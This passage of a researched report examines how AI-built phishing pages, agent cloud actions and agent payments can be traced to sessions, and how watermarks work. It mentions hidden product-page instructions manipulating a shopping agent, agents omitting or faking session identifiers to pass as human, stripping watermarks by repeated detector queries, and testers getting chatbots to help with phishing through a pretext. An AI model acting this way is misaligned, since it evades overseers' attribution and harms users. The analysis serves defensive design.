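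Other traces are accidental. Bordjiba and De la Hoz found that the phishing pages' copied logos were also on Vercel's servers, so the image addresses in a page can show where its files came from. Netcraft found leftover prompt text in some fraudulent sites, including the model's warnings about phishing. Such text is good evidence that an AI wrote the page, and the provider could search its logs for any unusual wording.

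| Trace | Does the builder document it? | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable subdomain | Yes | Project |
| "Edit with Lovable" badge | Yes | At least to the builder |
| Replit badge | Yes | The app's cover page |
| Generator tag | Varies | Usually only the software |
| Image addresses | No | Host, sometimes a project |
| Database address | Yes, for Lovable | Project, if Lovable runs the database |
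| Leftover prompt text | No | Possibly a session, after a log search |
| v0 deployment record | Yes | Chat and version |

v0 keeps a record of each deployment, or published copy of a site, outside the page, and this record comes closest to identifying a session. According to v0's documentation, it includes the IDs of the deployment's chat and version. v0 has since deprecated the documented method for fetching the record, along with the project ID in it, but still lists the chat and version IDs as required fields. A chat can continue for days and include several sessions, so the version ID helps to find the right session.

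The bank's fraud team can't fetch this record, because v0 requires an account's API key. So v0 sites already have a link from page to session, but only the customer and the company can follow it. Lovable's customers also build through a chat attached to the project, so Lovable's staff can probably find the prompts once they have found the project.

### Removing a page that the builder hosts

Suppose the fake login page is at `examplebank-login.lovable.app`. Under Lovable's *Phishing/Fraud Report*, an impersonated company should send the fraudulent address, its own official address and proof that it owns the brand. Lovable's current *Platform Rules* (2026) also allow a project ID in place of the fraudulent address. An outsider seldom knows that ID and doesn't need it, since Lovable can look up the project from the address.

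The rules ban fake login pages and treat one-to-one copies of known sites, with the real names and logos, as malicious. So a reviewer can remove the fake page without reading any prompts, much as PyPI removed the malicious package without knowing who had published it.

The builder's records become more useful after that, because Lovable can check what else the same account has published and the fraud team doesn't have to find those pages one by one. When Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable matched them with phishing sites its staff had already discovered, and took down a cluster of hundreds of domains the same week. Proofpoint doesn't explain how Lovable connected them, so the case shows that a builder can find related pages in bulk, but not that it needed session records to do so.

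One of Proofpoint's examples shows how tracing a site to its project can lead to the wrong person. In June 2025, nearly 3,500 messages led to fake UPS pages that sent victims' card details to a Telegram channel. The site came from a Lovable project called "ups-flow-harvester". Like other projects from free accounts, it was open to "remixing", so anyone could copy it, change the branding and Telegram details with a prompt, and start a new campaign. If somebody remixes an innocent shop's website into a phishing page, most of the code will come from the shop owner's sessions. To find the fraudster, the builder has to check who published the copy and which session added the code that steals the data.

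Removing the builder's page may also leave the rest of the operation running. In the February campaign, the Lovable page only led visitors to a second page, which stole their passwords. Taking down the first page breaks the links in emails people have already received, but the fraudster can put up a replacement and send more emails unless somebody also removes the second page. The session log could help identify that second page, because the fraudster probably had to tell the builder where to send visitors.

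### How long removal takes

Netcraft, which removes phishing sites for its customers, reports a median time of 33 minutes for its takedowns in general. The median for sites made with AI builders may differ. Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours and prioritizes active phishing, but the 24 hours is a commitment rather than a measured response time. Neither company compares removals that used a session link with removals that didn't.

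Some reports get no answer. A Cloud86 employee complained on Vercel's forum that a page impersonating Cloud86 was still collecting customers' passwords after several reports. This is only one employee's account, but the complaint included the page's address, which was enough for Vercel to find the deployment, and a session identifier would not have made anyone read the report sooner.

Even 33 minutes is a long time compared with the 30 seconds it takes to build a page, so Lovable has put much of its effort into stopping pages before anyone visits them. *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) reported that automatic checks were blocking about 1,000 projects a day and that staff had taken down more than 300 sites in two weeks. Guardio, which had given Lovable the worst score in its test, now supplies a scanner that checks every site created there. These figures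 and descriptions come from the companies selling the services and don't include the number of phishing pages that got through.

Fraudsters often come back after a page is removed. DeHarty notes in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) that nothing stops an attacker from making another v0 site when one is gone. Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* (2026) describes a campaign that used pages on Vercel to install remote-access software on victims' computers. Another security company had documented it in June 2025, and it was still active in January 2026.

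A fraudster whose account is suspended may need only a new email address to open another free one, and the old and new pages then no longer share an account. Session records might still link them if both accounts used the same unusual prompt, uploaded the same screenshot of the bank's page or set up the pages to send stolen data to the same Telegram channel. The channel is the best of these clues because the fraudster needs it to receive the data. A shared prompt is poor evidence on its own because fraudsters can pass prompts around.

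### The same page after export

The fraudster could export the project before the bank notices it. Lovable lets customers on any plan sync their code to an outside repository, and paying customers can also download it as a ZIP file. If the fraudster then puts the site on another host under a newly bought domain, Lovable cannot take that copy down.

The fraud team can now report the site to three other parties. The new host can remove the files. The registrar that sold the domain name can suspend it, so the address stops working wherever the files are. The companies that maintain browser blocklists can have browsers warn people before they open the page, which protects many of them even if the host never replies. Netcraft passes the reports it receives to major browsers and antivirus companies for this purpose.

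A relay service can hide the new host. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, sends abuse reports to the domain's owner or the account's abuse contact and asks for a reply within 24 hours. If there is no such contact, it sends them to the hosting company. The owner of a fake bank page's domain is probably the fraudster, so it makes sense for the fraud team to contact the host and the blocklists directly.

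Lovable may still have some control if the fraudster moved only the visible part of the site. Many Lovable projects have a database and login system that Lovable runs, and these can stay there after the pages move. Building the site puts the database's address in the page's code, where the fraud team may be able to read it. If stolen passwords are going into that database, Lovable can identify the project and shut the database off. The page would stay online but could no longer store passwords there. Shutting off the database won't stop a fraudster who sends the passwords straight to Telegram, as the fake UPS site did with card details.

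If the fraudster published the site on Lovable before exporting it, the lovable.app address keeps showing the last published version until someone takes it offline. Lovable could compare that version with the page on the new host. A close match would suggest a project to investigate, although someone else could have copied the page from the public site.

Exported source code contains further clues, such as Lovable's own packages in the project's dependency list, but visitors normally can't see that list because they receive the built page. absastreon's *How I built Lovable-Eject* describes a free script that removes the Lovable-specific settings from an exported project in about thirty seconds. The developer wrote it because the leftover settings made it annoying to use other hosts, so honest customers will remove these traces too.

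Searching for exact copies of a known phishing page also often fails. KELA, a threat-intelligence company, explains that fraudsters can have an AI tool regenerate a page with small changes, which gives each copy a new hash. If the fraudster used one of the public clones of v0 that Bordjiba and De la Hoz found on GitHub, Vercel has no record of the session.

### Whether to put a session identifier in every page

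A site builder could add a session identifier to the code of each page it makes. This would hardly speed up the removal of pages that the builder hosts, because their addresses already identify the project. The identifier would be more useful after a page is exported to another host, where the address no longer identifies the project. A fraud team that found the same identifier on pages at five hosts could report them together, and the builder could look up the account even if the fraudster had moved the database.

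A careful fraudster would delete the identifier, but some fraudsters leave even prompt text in their phishing pages, so the identifier would catch some of them. Ordinary customers, though, would have no reason to remove it, so most identifiers on the web would soon belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

A fraudster could copy an identifier from a small shop's website into a phishing page, just as an attacker can copy an unsigned identifier from one code file to another. If the builder then suspended the shop's account based on the identifier alone, the shop would lose its website and the phishing page would stay online. A builder such as Lovable or Vercel can avoid this by checking its own deployment records for the reported address. If the page is on another company's servers, the builder may have no such record and should treat the identifier only as a reason to investigate further.

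Acting against a whole account also does more damage when it is a mistake. In the Vercel forum post *I am using vercel to host my project which is completely open-sourced*, the owner of a link-shortening service complained that Vercel had banned their account because other people had used the service for scam links. Removing only the scam links would have left the other links working.

The session log may help correct some mistakes, for example by showing that a company built a fake login page to train its own staff. But a fraudster can type the same explanation into a prompt, and Guardio's testers got ChatGPT and Claude to cooperate by giving a similar one. The stated purpose is therefore weaker evidence than what the page did with the passwords.

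Lovable's *How can we help?* lists separate appeal forms for removed sites and disabled accounts. According to the European Commission, EU law also requires hosting services to tell users why they removed something. The Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. This shows that appeals are worth having, but 30% is far too high an estimate of how often phishing removals are wrong, because most of those decisions had nothing to do with phishing and people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right.

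Like session links in commits, public identifiers could also connect work that one person published under two names. For example, an employee might use one session to make a personal website and an anonymous site about unsafe conditions at work, and the employer could match the two by their shared identifier. The site builder could prevent this by giving each page its own random identifier, and could still connect both pages to the session in its private records.

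The employer could then file a complaint and ask who made the site. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes people using defamation claims and European regulations to pressure platforms over lawful speech. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, says it routinely resists such demands and tells users about complaints unless the law forbids it. A builder can follow the same practice with phishing reports. It can remove the page impersonating the bank, check the account for others and tell the bank the page is gone, without handing over the customer's name or the session log.

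## Payments and cloud actions taken by agents

A payment or a request to a cloud service takes effect only when the other party accepts it. A shop or cloud company can therefore require credentials that link the request to an agent session, and refuse any request without them. It also keeps its own record of the request, from which the agent's operator can't remove anything. By contrast, a fraudster can delete the session identifier from a fake login page and the page will work just as well.

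So far, receivers have mostly asked only for a valid account with the right permissions. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents their own identities. The rest ran them on shared keys or employees' logins, so the receiver's records may not show that an agent was involved.

### From a coding session to Amazon's log

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, keeps a log called CloudTrail of the requests that people and programs make in a customer's account. If Dana's coding agent deletes a storage folder using Dana's login, CloudTrail normally shows that Dana deleted it. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, describes a way to add the agent's session to the log:

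1. Dana asks Claude Code to clean up old files. Claude Code runs AWS's command-line program and passes it some environment variables, which are named values that a program hands to the programs it starts. One of them is `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`. Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`, and another coding agent, Amp, sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`.
2. The AWS program needs credentials, so it starts a small helper program that Dana's employer has installed. The helper looks for these variables.
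3. The helper sends what it found to the employer's identity provider, the server that vouches for employees' logins. To prove that it is the genuine helper, it uses a key in the Mac's security chip that no other program can use.
4. The identity provider issues a signed token that names Dana, the agent and the session.
5. AWS checks the token and returns temporary credentials. A new AWS feature, trusted identity propagation, copies the details from the token into CloudTrail.

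Here is a shortened, invented entry for the deleted folder, based on Steele's sample:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-02T09:14:31Z",
  "eventName": "DeleteBucket",
  "userIdentity": {
    "onBehalfOf": { "subject": "dana", "subjectType": "user" },
    "transactionContext": { "IdentityProvider": {
      "agent": "claude-code",
      "agent_session": "session_EXAMPLE",
      "device_serial": "EXAMPLE",
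      "agent_evidence": "env"
    } }
  }
}
```

Dana's colleagues can use the session identifier to search the session log for the instruction that led to the deletion. The last field, `env`, shows that the helper got the identifier from an environment variable, which helps readers judge how much to trust the identifier.

This is a demonstration for agents on engineers' Macs, and it relies on a macOS 27 feature that lets a server check that a request came from an unmodified copy of an app. Steele says AI wrote all the code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely. Other companies would have to build something similar before their logs included agent sessions.

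### Leaving out the session or inventing one

An agent on Dana's laptop can't create its own token because it doesn't have the identity provider's signing key. It also can't replace the helper with a program that always reports a human, because the replacement couldn't use the key in the security chip. Steele also protects saved credentials. The helper encrypts them and ties the encryption to whether it detected an agent, so an agent can't use credentials saved while Dana was typing the commands.

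The environment variable is the weak point, because an agent can start a program with any variables. If it leaves out the session identifier and also hides which program started the helper, the request looks like Dana's own. Steele acknowledges this, calls the detection "best-effort" and says the aim is better operations rather than tight security. An agent could presumably also supply another session's identifier. The helper would accept it and the identity provider would sign it, but that other session's log wouldn't contain the command.

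This is good enough for accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder has no reason to hide. Steele also suggests a stricter use, in which AWS lets a person read certain files but refuses the same request from that person's agent. That seems riskier, because it gives an agent trying to read the files a reason to pass as human. Requiring a fingerprint for sensitive access, an extension Steele mentions, would be safer, because a request without a session identifier wouldn't automatically get a human's permissions.

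The employer also has to refuse every other kind of credential. If an old access key still works, anyone who steals it can bypass the helper, and CloudTrail will show the key's owner but not the session.

### A 120-dollar purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026. Its development is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own. The purchase described below therefore follows the specification rather than a real shop's implementation.

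AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* centres on mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money what the agent may spend. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one specific purchase.

Suppose Dana tells a shopping agent to buy a pair of 140-dollar boots if the price falls to 130 dollars or less.

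1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair of these boots from this shop, and the other allows a payment of up to 130 dollars to the shop. Both contain the agent's public key, so that nobody without the matching secret key can use them.
2. Dana reads both on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves them with a fingerprint.
3. The price drops to 120 dollars. The shop writes out the order and signs it.
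4. The agent puts the order's hash into a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and signs both with its own key.
5. The company that holds Dana's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against the limit and issues a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor.
6. The shop signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

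| Record | Who signs it | Who checks or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate: these boots, this shop | Dana, or the agent's supplier | Shop |
| Open payment mandate: up to $130 | Dana, or the agent's supplier | Wallet company, processor |
| Order: one pair, $120 | Shop | Agent |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Shop |
| Closed payment mandate: $120 | Agent | Wallet company, processor |
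| Order receipt | Shop | Agent |
| Payment receipt | Processor | Agent, wallet company |

It matters whether Dana or the agent's supplier signs the mandates. Dana can sign with a key tied to a digital credential from a bank or another issuer. Alternatively, the supplier can sign after Dana approves the purchase in its app. This is simpler, but the evidence of Dana's consent then comes from the company that Dana may later blame for the purchase.

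The shop sees the order, the limits that apply to it, the agent's key and the payment token. It isn't supposed to need the 130-dollar limit, and a shop that knew the limit would have less reason to charge 120. But AP2 allows one company to be both shop and processor, and that company sees everything. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider shopping protocol that works with AP2, also sends the payment mandate in the token field of the shop's own checkout request, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. The shop could then read the limit unless that field is encrypted or the limit is left out.

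If Dana is present when the agent is ready to buy, Dana sees the final 120-dollar order and approves the closed mandates directly, so the agent's key doesn't have to sign anything.

### How a dispute over the boots would go

Suppose Dana tells the bank that nobody authorised the payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the investigator collects the mandates and receipts, verifies the signatures and recalculates the hash of the shop's order. The hash must match both closed mandates, and each receipt must match its mandate. If everything matches, the evidence shows that somebody approved a payment of up to 130 dollars for these boots and that the shop sold them for 120. Dana's complaint would probably fail, unless someone else had used Dana's device or the agent's supplier had signed without asking.

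A closed payment mandate for 150 dollars would exceed Dana's limit, so the wallet company should have rejected it. If the shop sent the wrong boots, the order it signed would be evidence against it.

AP2 leaves it to the payment networks to decide who bears the loss. It doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how an investigator obtains them. The bank's side has the payment mandate but may not have the order. The specification suggests that an investigator could one day use the payment mandate's transaction ID, which is the order's hash, to request the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent automatically.

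A dispute is harder to settle when somebody deceived the agent. A product page might contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to propose a worse pair of boots, which Dana then approves without looking closely. Aviv and colleagues point out that the signatures protect data only after signing and that an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads beforehand. They list 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. Their demonstration attacks covered all eight.

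AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such manipulation, so they rely on the limits to contain the damage. That is sensible, since Dana can lose at most 130 dollars to a shop on the approved list. The mandates can't show why the agent chose those boots, but the session log could, because it should contain the text from the product page and the agent's response to it.

### What Visa's and Mastercard's protocols record

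Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses an earlier problem, how a shop can tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its requests and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* says the agent tells the shop whether it is browsing or buying and whether the customer already has an account there, and can also send payment details. The shop can check the agent's public key against Visa's registry of approved agents.

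In the boots example, the shop would learn that an approved agent had come to buy and might recognise Dana as an existing customer. The agent's signature isn't evidence that Dana agreed to pay 120 dollars, because it is made with the agent's key. The same key also signs the customer and payment data, according to the Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party guide.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, is much closer to AP2. Its signatures form three layers:

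- The company that issues Dana's credential signs a record that ties the credential to a key on Dana's device. This lasts about a year.
- The device's key signs Dana's limits, along with the agent's public key. Dana's permission to buy the boots for up to 130 dollars could last from a day to 30 days.
- The agent signs the 120-dollar payment for the card network and the order for the shop. These last about five minutes, and a shared hash connects them.

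If Dana approves the final order in person, the third layer isn't needed and the agent only forwards Dana's signature. Like AP2, Mastercard's draft leaves dispute resolution to others.

### The missing session identifier

The payment protocols identify the user's consent, the agent's key or both. In the documents cited here, none has a standard field for a session.

| System | What the receiver can check | Session identifier |
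|---|---|---|
| Steele's AWS helper | The employer's server issued the token | Yes |
| AP2 0.2 | The user approved the purchase or its limits | No such field |
| Visa | An approved agent sent the request | None in the overview |
| Mastercard 0.1 | The user approved the purchase or its limits | None in the overview |

This is the content of the closed payment mandate for Dana's boots, with the amount in cents:

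```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "HASH_OF_SIGNED_ORDER",
  "payee": { "id": "shop_1", "name": "Example Boots" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 12000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card_1", "type": "card" }
}
```

A company could add a session identifier in AP2's optional field for risk signals, but other companies would have no reason to expect it there. Mastercard's specification may also have room for one. *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* (Pico, 2026) describes an optional extension called `agent_attestation`, though Pico is promoting a product for use in that extension.

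Leaving out a session identifier makes sense given the protocols' purpose. AP2 is meant to limit what an agent can do so that nobody has to trust it, and a shop can check that a pair of boots is within a 130-dollar limit without knowing which session chose them. A session identifier would help most in disputes about manipulation.

The transaction ID, which is a hash, can help trace a purchase back to the agent session that made it. Under AP2, the agent should store its mandates with the receipts after a successful purchase. The agent's supplier could therefore search its records for the exact hash, which is far more reliable than searching for similar text. The search fails if the supplier has deleted the records or never stored the mandates with the session.

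Two individual IETF drafts, neither with official standing, would tie payments more closely to the agent. The Intent Token would tie each authorisation to the agent session and the specific action, but it is the subject of a pending patent application, which could discourage companies from adopting it. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026) would instead tie the payment key to the running code, with fresh evidence for each payment. That would help show which software made a payment, but the same software can run thousands of sessions.

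Shops can require any of this only if they can tell that a customer is an agent. A fraudster's agent that fills in an ordinary checkout form with a stolen card number looks much like a human customer. A shop that refused every customer without a mandate would lose most of its business.

### Stablecoin payments name a wallet

Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The x402 protocol lets a website answer an agent's request with a price. The agent signs a transfer, and a company called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can change unnoticed. If Dana's agent bought the boots this way, anyone could see years later that one wallet had sent another 120 dollars, but not Dana's name, the agent's name or the session.

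*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of the stablecoin USDC, because the exchange with the website happens elsewhere. The blockchain record therefore doesn't show that an agent was involved. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified x402 payments by looking for transfers submitted by known facilitators. It counted 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain in 280 days, worth 44.1 million dollars in total, or about 32 cents each on average. About 85% of the payments were fictitious or stayed within a group of linked wallets, so the total is poor evidence of how much agents buy.

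An investigator can easily blame the wrong party for a payment. The address that submits the payment belongs to the facilitator, the wallet that signs it may belong to a customer, and one operator may control thousands of wallets. Shared funding doesn't prove that wallets share an owner. Ling and colleagues note that companies that manage wallets for many customers often fund them all from one account. Such a company may know who the customer is, so it is worth asking.

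The seller and the facilitator may also have information that isn't on the blockchain. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each payment request includes the address of what the agent is buying, a description and a reason, all in plain text. An investigator could match these details with a session log. These details can also reveal private information, for example if the agent writes that it needs an article about a particular illness.

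### One key across many shops

If Dana's agent uses one key for every purchase, a pharmacy and a bookshop can compare their records and see that the same agent bought from both. They learn little from this if both already have Dana's name and delivery address. The match is more informative when the agent buys something digital, such as an article, from a seller who otherwise wouldn't know who the reader was.

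AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the agent to hide the parts of an open mandate that the shop doesn't need. If Dana approved five shops, each shop sees only its own name, and the trusted surface can add decoy hashes so a shop can't count the hidden entries. These measures don't hide the agent's key, and AP2 has no rule about changing it.

The simplest fix is to use a new key for each open mandate, which AP2's design allows. The agent's supplier could keep a private list matching each key to its session, as with random identifiers for web pages.

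Changing the agent's key isn't enough if Dana's own credential signs the mandates, because a shop needs the credential's public key to check the signature, and that key stays the same. Mastercard's credential lasts about a year, and the sample credential in AP2's documentation is valid for more than six years. If the agent's supplier signs instead, all its customers can share one signing key, so the key doesn't identify Dana individually, but this leaves weaker evidence of Dana's consent in a dispute with that supplier.

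Visa's protocol has a different weakness because it is partly meant to recognise returning customers. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Cloudflare, which worked with both card networks, lists linking an agent to a consumer's identity as a benefit for merchants. The payment details can include a hash of the card data, according to Finextra's *Deep dive the role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce*. Unless the agent mixes a different value into the hash for each shop, the hash would be the same everywhere Dana used the card, and the shops could match it even if the agent's key changed every time.

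## Watermarks and file labels, and what the law asks of them

Signatures, trailers and payment records are separate data stored alongside an artifact. If somebody copies only the text of a web page, the copy doesn't include that data. A text watermark survives copying because it consists of the word choices themselves.

Anthropic and several other large AI companies are adding watermarks to their models' text to comply with EU law. Claude's watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, so on its own it can't help the bank's fraud team trace the fake login page to a particular session. Researchers have designed other watermarks that carry a message, which could in principle be a session number.

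### How Claude's text watermark works

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the method roughly as follows:

1. Claude works out how likely each possible next word is. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely, and "sugary" is not.
2. Normally a random number settles the choice between likely words. With the watermark, a calculation on a secret key and the few preceding words settles it instead.
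3. Claude writes the chosen word and repeats the process. Because the preceding words have changed, "overcast" may win in one sentence and "grey" in the next.
4. To check a text, a detector with the same key repeats the calculation and measures how well the words fit it. The result is a probability that Claude was involved.

The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses words through a tournament between candidates. In a much simplified form, the key and the preceding words determine a 0 or a 1 for each candidate, as if by coin toss. The model draws two candidates in the usual way and keeps the one with a 1, or either if they tie. When the two candidates are different words, the chosen word would have a 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with about half the time in ordinary text.

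Over 200 such choices, that means about 150 ones instead of 100, which practically never happens by chance. Over 12 choices, it means 9 instead of 6, and ordinary text would reach 9 or more about 7% of the time. A detector therefore needs a fairly long text.

### Short pages, rewritten text and code

The fake login page is about forty words long, which is probably too short to check for a watermark. According to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for this reason.

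Editing weakens the watermark too. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human's text, only the corrections carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them for a detector to find it.

The watermark is weaker in code than in most prose because changing one word often breaks a program. Comments can be worded more freely, so the watermark can be stronger there, but minifying a page usually deletes them. The remaining code may have little or no detectable watermark.

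Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

Even a clear detection doesn't establish that Claude wrote the text, since Claude may have only translated or heavily edited it. Anyone with a Claude account can put a genuine watermark on somebody else's ideas by asking Claude to paraphrase them. Some watermarks can also be forged. The United Nations University describes experiments at ETH Zurich in which researchers questioned a watermarked model until they could imitate its watermark on human-written text. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50. The experiments date from 2024, so they don't show how hard Claude's watermark is to forge.

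Anthropic states that nothing in the watermark or its key reveals the user, their organisation or their chats. This deliberate choice is the most important limit for tracing, because the watermark would not show that two fake pages came from the same session. It also limits the loss of privacy, since an employer who finds the watermark in an anonymous complaint learns only that the author may have used Claude, as many people do.

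A detected watermark could still help the fraud team by suggesting which provider to ask for a log search. But the team may not be able to run the detector. It was in private preview at the start of December 2026, open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A bank investigating a stranger's page doesn't clearly fit any of these groups, so it might need the police to run the check.

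Restricting access to a watermark detector makes the watermark harder to remove. Choi, Gao and Duan point out in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) that anyone who can query a detector can change a file a little, check it again, and repeat until the watermark is gone. For a file with 10 to 30 places that can hold a mark, this takes only a few dozen queries. Limiting repeated checks of similar files would slow an attacker.

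### Signed labels on files

When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches a Content Credential, which is signed metadata in the C2PA format. Anyone can check the credential with a free tool. Like the text watermark, the credential shows that Claude made or processed the file but doesn't identify the user.

Unlike a text watermark, metadata has room for a session identifier of any practical length. Anthropic could add a random identifier that only its own staff could look up, so leaving it out is a choice about privacy.

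Metadata is easily lost. Converting an image to another format, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the credential. Many websites re-save uploaded images to make them smaller, so a credential can disappear without anyone trying to hide anything. Text loses metadata even more easily. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, notes that pasting text from a document into an email loses all of the document's metadata.

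A company can use both watermarks and metadata labels for images. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI joined the C2PA coalition and arranged to put Google's SynthID watermark in its images. The watermark is meant to survive screenshots and resizing, so it may remain after the metadata is lost.

Neither label would help much with the fake login page. The page is an HTML file, which isn't among the file types Anthropic lists as examples. The bank's logo would have a credential only if Claude had made or processed the image file, and a fraudster can copy the logo from the bank's website.

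### How many bits it takes to name a session

A watermark can also carry a message, which the detector reads as a string of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so identifying one session among *N* takes at least log₂ *N* bits.

A provider that runs a billion sessions a day would need 365 billion different numbers to identify every session in a year. This takes at least 39 bits, because 38 bits give only about 275 billion numbers and 39 give about 550 billion.

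In practice the message must be longer, because a decoder produces a string of bits from any text, including text a human wrote. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) criticises most earlier evaluations for testing decoders only on text known to have a watermark. Testing only on such text would be a serious mistake with session numbers, because 365 billion of the 550 billion possible numbers would belong to real sessions, and an unmarked page would therefore point to an innocent session about two times in three.

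The usual remedy is to add check bits, which are calculated from the rest of the message so that a random string rarely passes the check. With *k* check bits, about one random string in 2<sup>*k*</sup> passes. Sixteen check bits would let through about one unmarked page in 65,000 and make the message 55 bits long, not counting any bits for correcting errors.

Many watermark designs assign each word to one part of the message. In a 300-word text, a 55-bit message would then have only five or six words for each bit, and some of those would carry no evidence because the model had no choice of word. Gloaguen and colleagues instead make every word carry a little evidence about every bit. The decoder takes a majority vote on each bit and can also report a confidence level for the result.

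Their scheme recovered 32-bit and 64-bit messages more often than the earlier ones they tested, but deleting or replacing 10% of the words left almost no 32-bit message intact under any of the schemes. Their scheme still got about 71% of the bits right after those edits, where guessing would get 50%, but it got only 51% after another model paraphrased the text. Gloaguen and colleagues call robust watermarking of this kind an open problem, at least for short texts and watermarks weak enough to preserve writing quality.

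*HiMark* (2026) reports a much better result, 90.01% extraction accuracy after paraphrasing, with 32 bits in 300 tokens. If this is the share of individual bits recovered, as in many such studies, and errors are independent, all 32 bits would be right only about 3% of the time. The paraphrasing and the strength of the watermark may also have differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

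A partly readable message could still help a provider search its logs. If the decoder were confident of 20 of the 39 bits, the candidates would shrink from 365 billion sessions to about 350,000. The provider could then compare the page's text with only those sessions. This works only if those 20 bits are right, so the provider would do well to widen the search if no candidate matches.

### Watermarks in code that name a user or a model

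Code offers fewer free choices than prose, and programmers and their tools constantly change it. Researchers have tried to watermark code by influencing the model's choices as it writes and by rewriting the finished code.

*CodeIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach. Its method favours words that fit the message, while a small second network predicts what kind of word the programming language allows next, so that the watermark does less damage to the code. The decoder tries every possible message and keeps the one that fits best. This takes about a million attempts at the method's limit of 20 bits, and a 39-bit session number would take half a million times as many.

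They tested their watermark only against cropping, arguing that code thieves are less likely to rename variables because renaming makes the code harder to read. That is a poor assumption for web pages, because ordinary build tools shorten variable names automatically.

*MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a watermark for tracing malicious code to a user. It skips comments, variable names and other parts that are easy to change. When some words are far more likely than the rest, the model can output one that doesn't follow the watermark, and half of the watermark's 24 bits record where this happened so that the decoder can correct for it. The remaining 12 bits can distinguish only 4,096 users, while a large provider has millions. The watermark can also fail when a program is too short, which caused 17 of the 45 failures on one model.

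Choi and colleagues took the second approach. Their method rewrites a finished program without changing what it does, so it works on code from any model. These two lines are equivalent, provided the program uses the new name throughout:

```python
if num_val <= 1:
if 1 >= NumVal:
```

The style of the variable name encodes two bits, and the direction of the comparison encodes one. A secret key determines which part of the message each choice belongs to. In longer files, each bit is decided by a vote across several choices, so the message can still be recovered after a few changes.

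The 24-bit message is a model's name, such as "gpt4". An earlier system from 2025, RoSeMary, had only four bits, enough for 16 names. Eight check bits bring the new message to 32 bits, and the test files with barely enough room for it averaged 42 lines. With the same number of check bits, a 39-bit session number would take up 47 bits.

Reformatting doesn't affect this watermark, because the detector uses the program's structure and ignores spacing. Renaming makes the message much harder to recover from short files than from long ones. After eight renames, the detector recovered the message from 97.6% of files averaging 94 lines, but from only 1.6% of the shortest files. It recovered the message from 58.8% of the programs that GPT-4.1 wrote.

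Having another AI model rewrite the code damages the watermark far more. Choi and colleagues gave watermarked files to five models with a one-line request to refactor them. The watermark survived in at most 1.6% of the files from the four stronger models, and in 32.8% of those from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which changed less of the code. They also prove that no watermark added by rewriting syntax can survive if the new version depends only on what the program does.

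In *SynMark*, Xu, Liu and Yin (2026) tried to keep watermarks readable after names in the code are changed. Many watermarks use the neighbouring words to decide which part of the message a word belongs to, so changing one name can make the decoder misread the words after it. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of equivalent programs to assign a word to the same part of the message before and after such changes.

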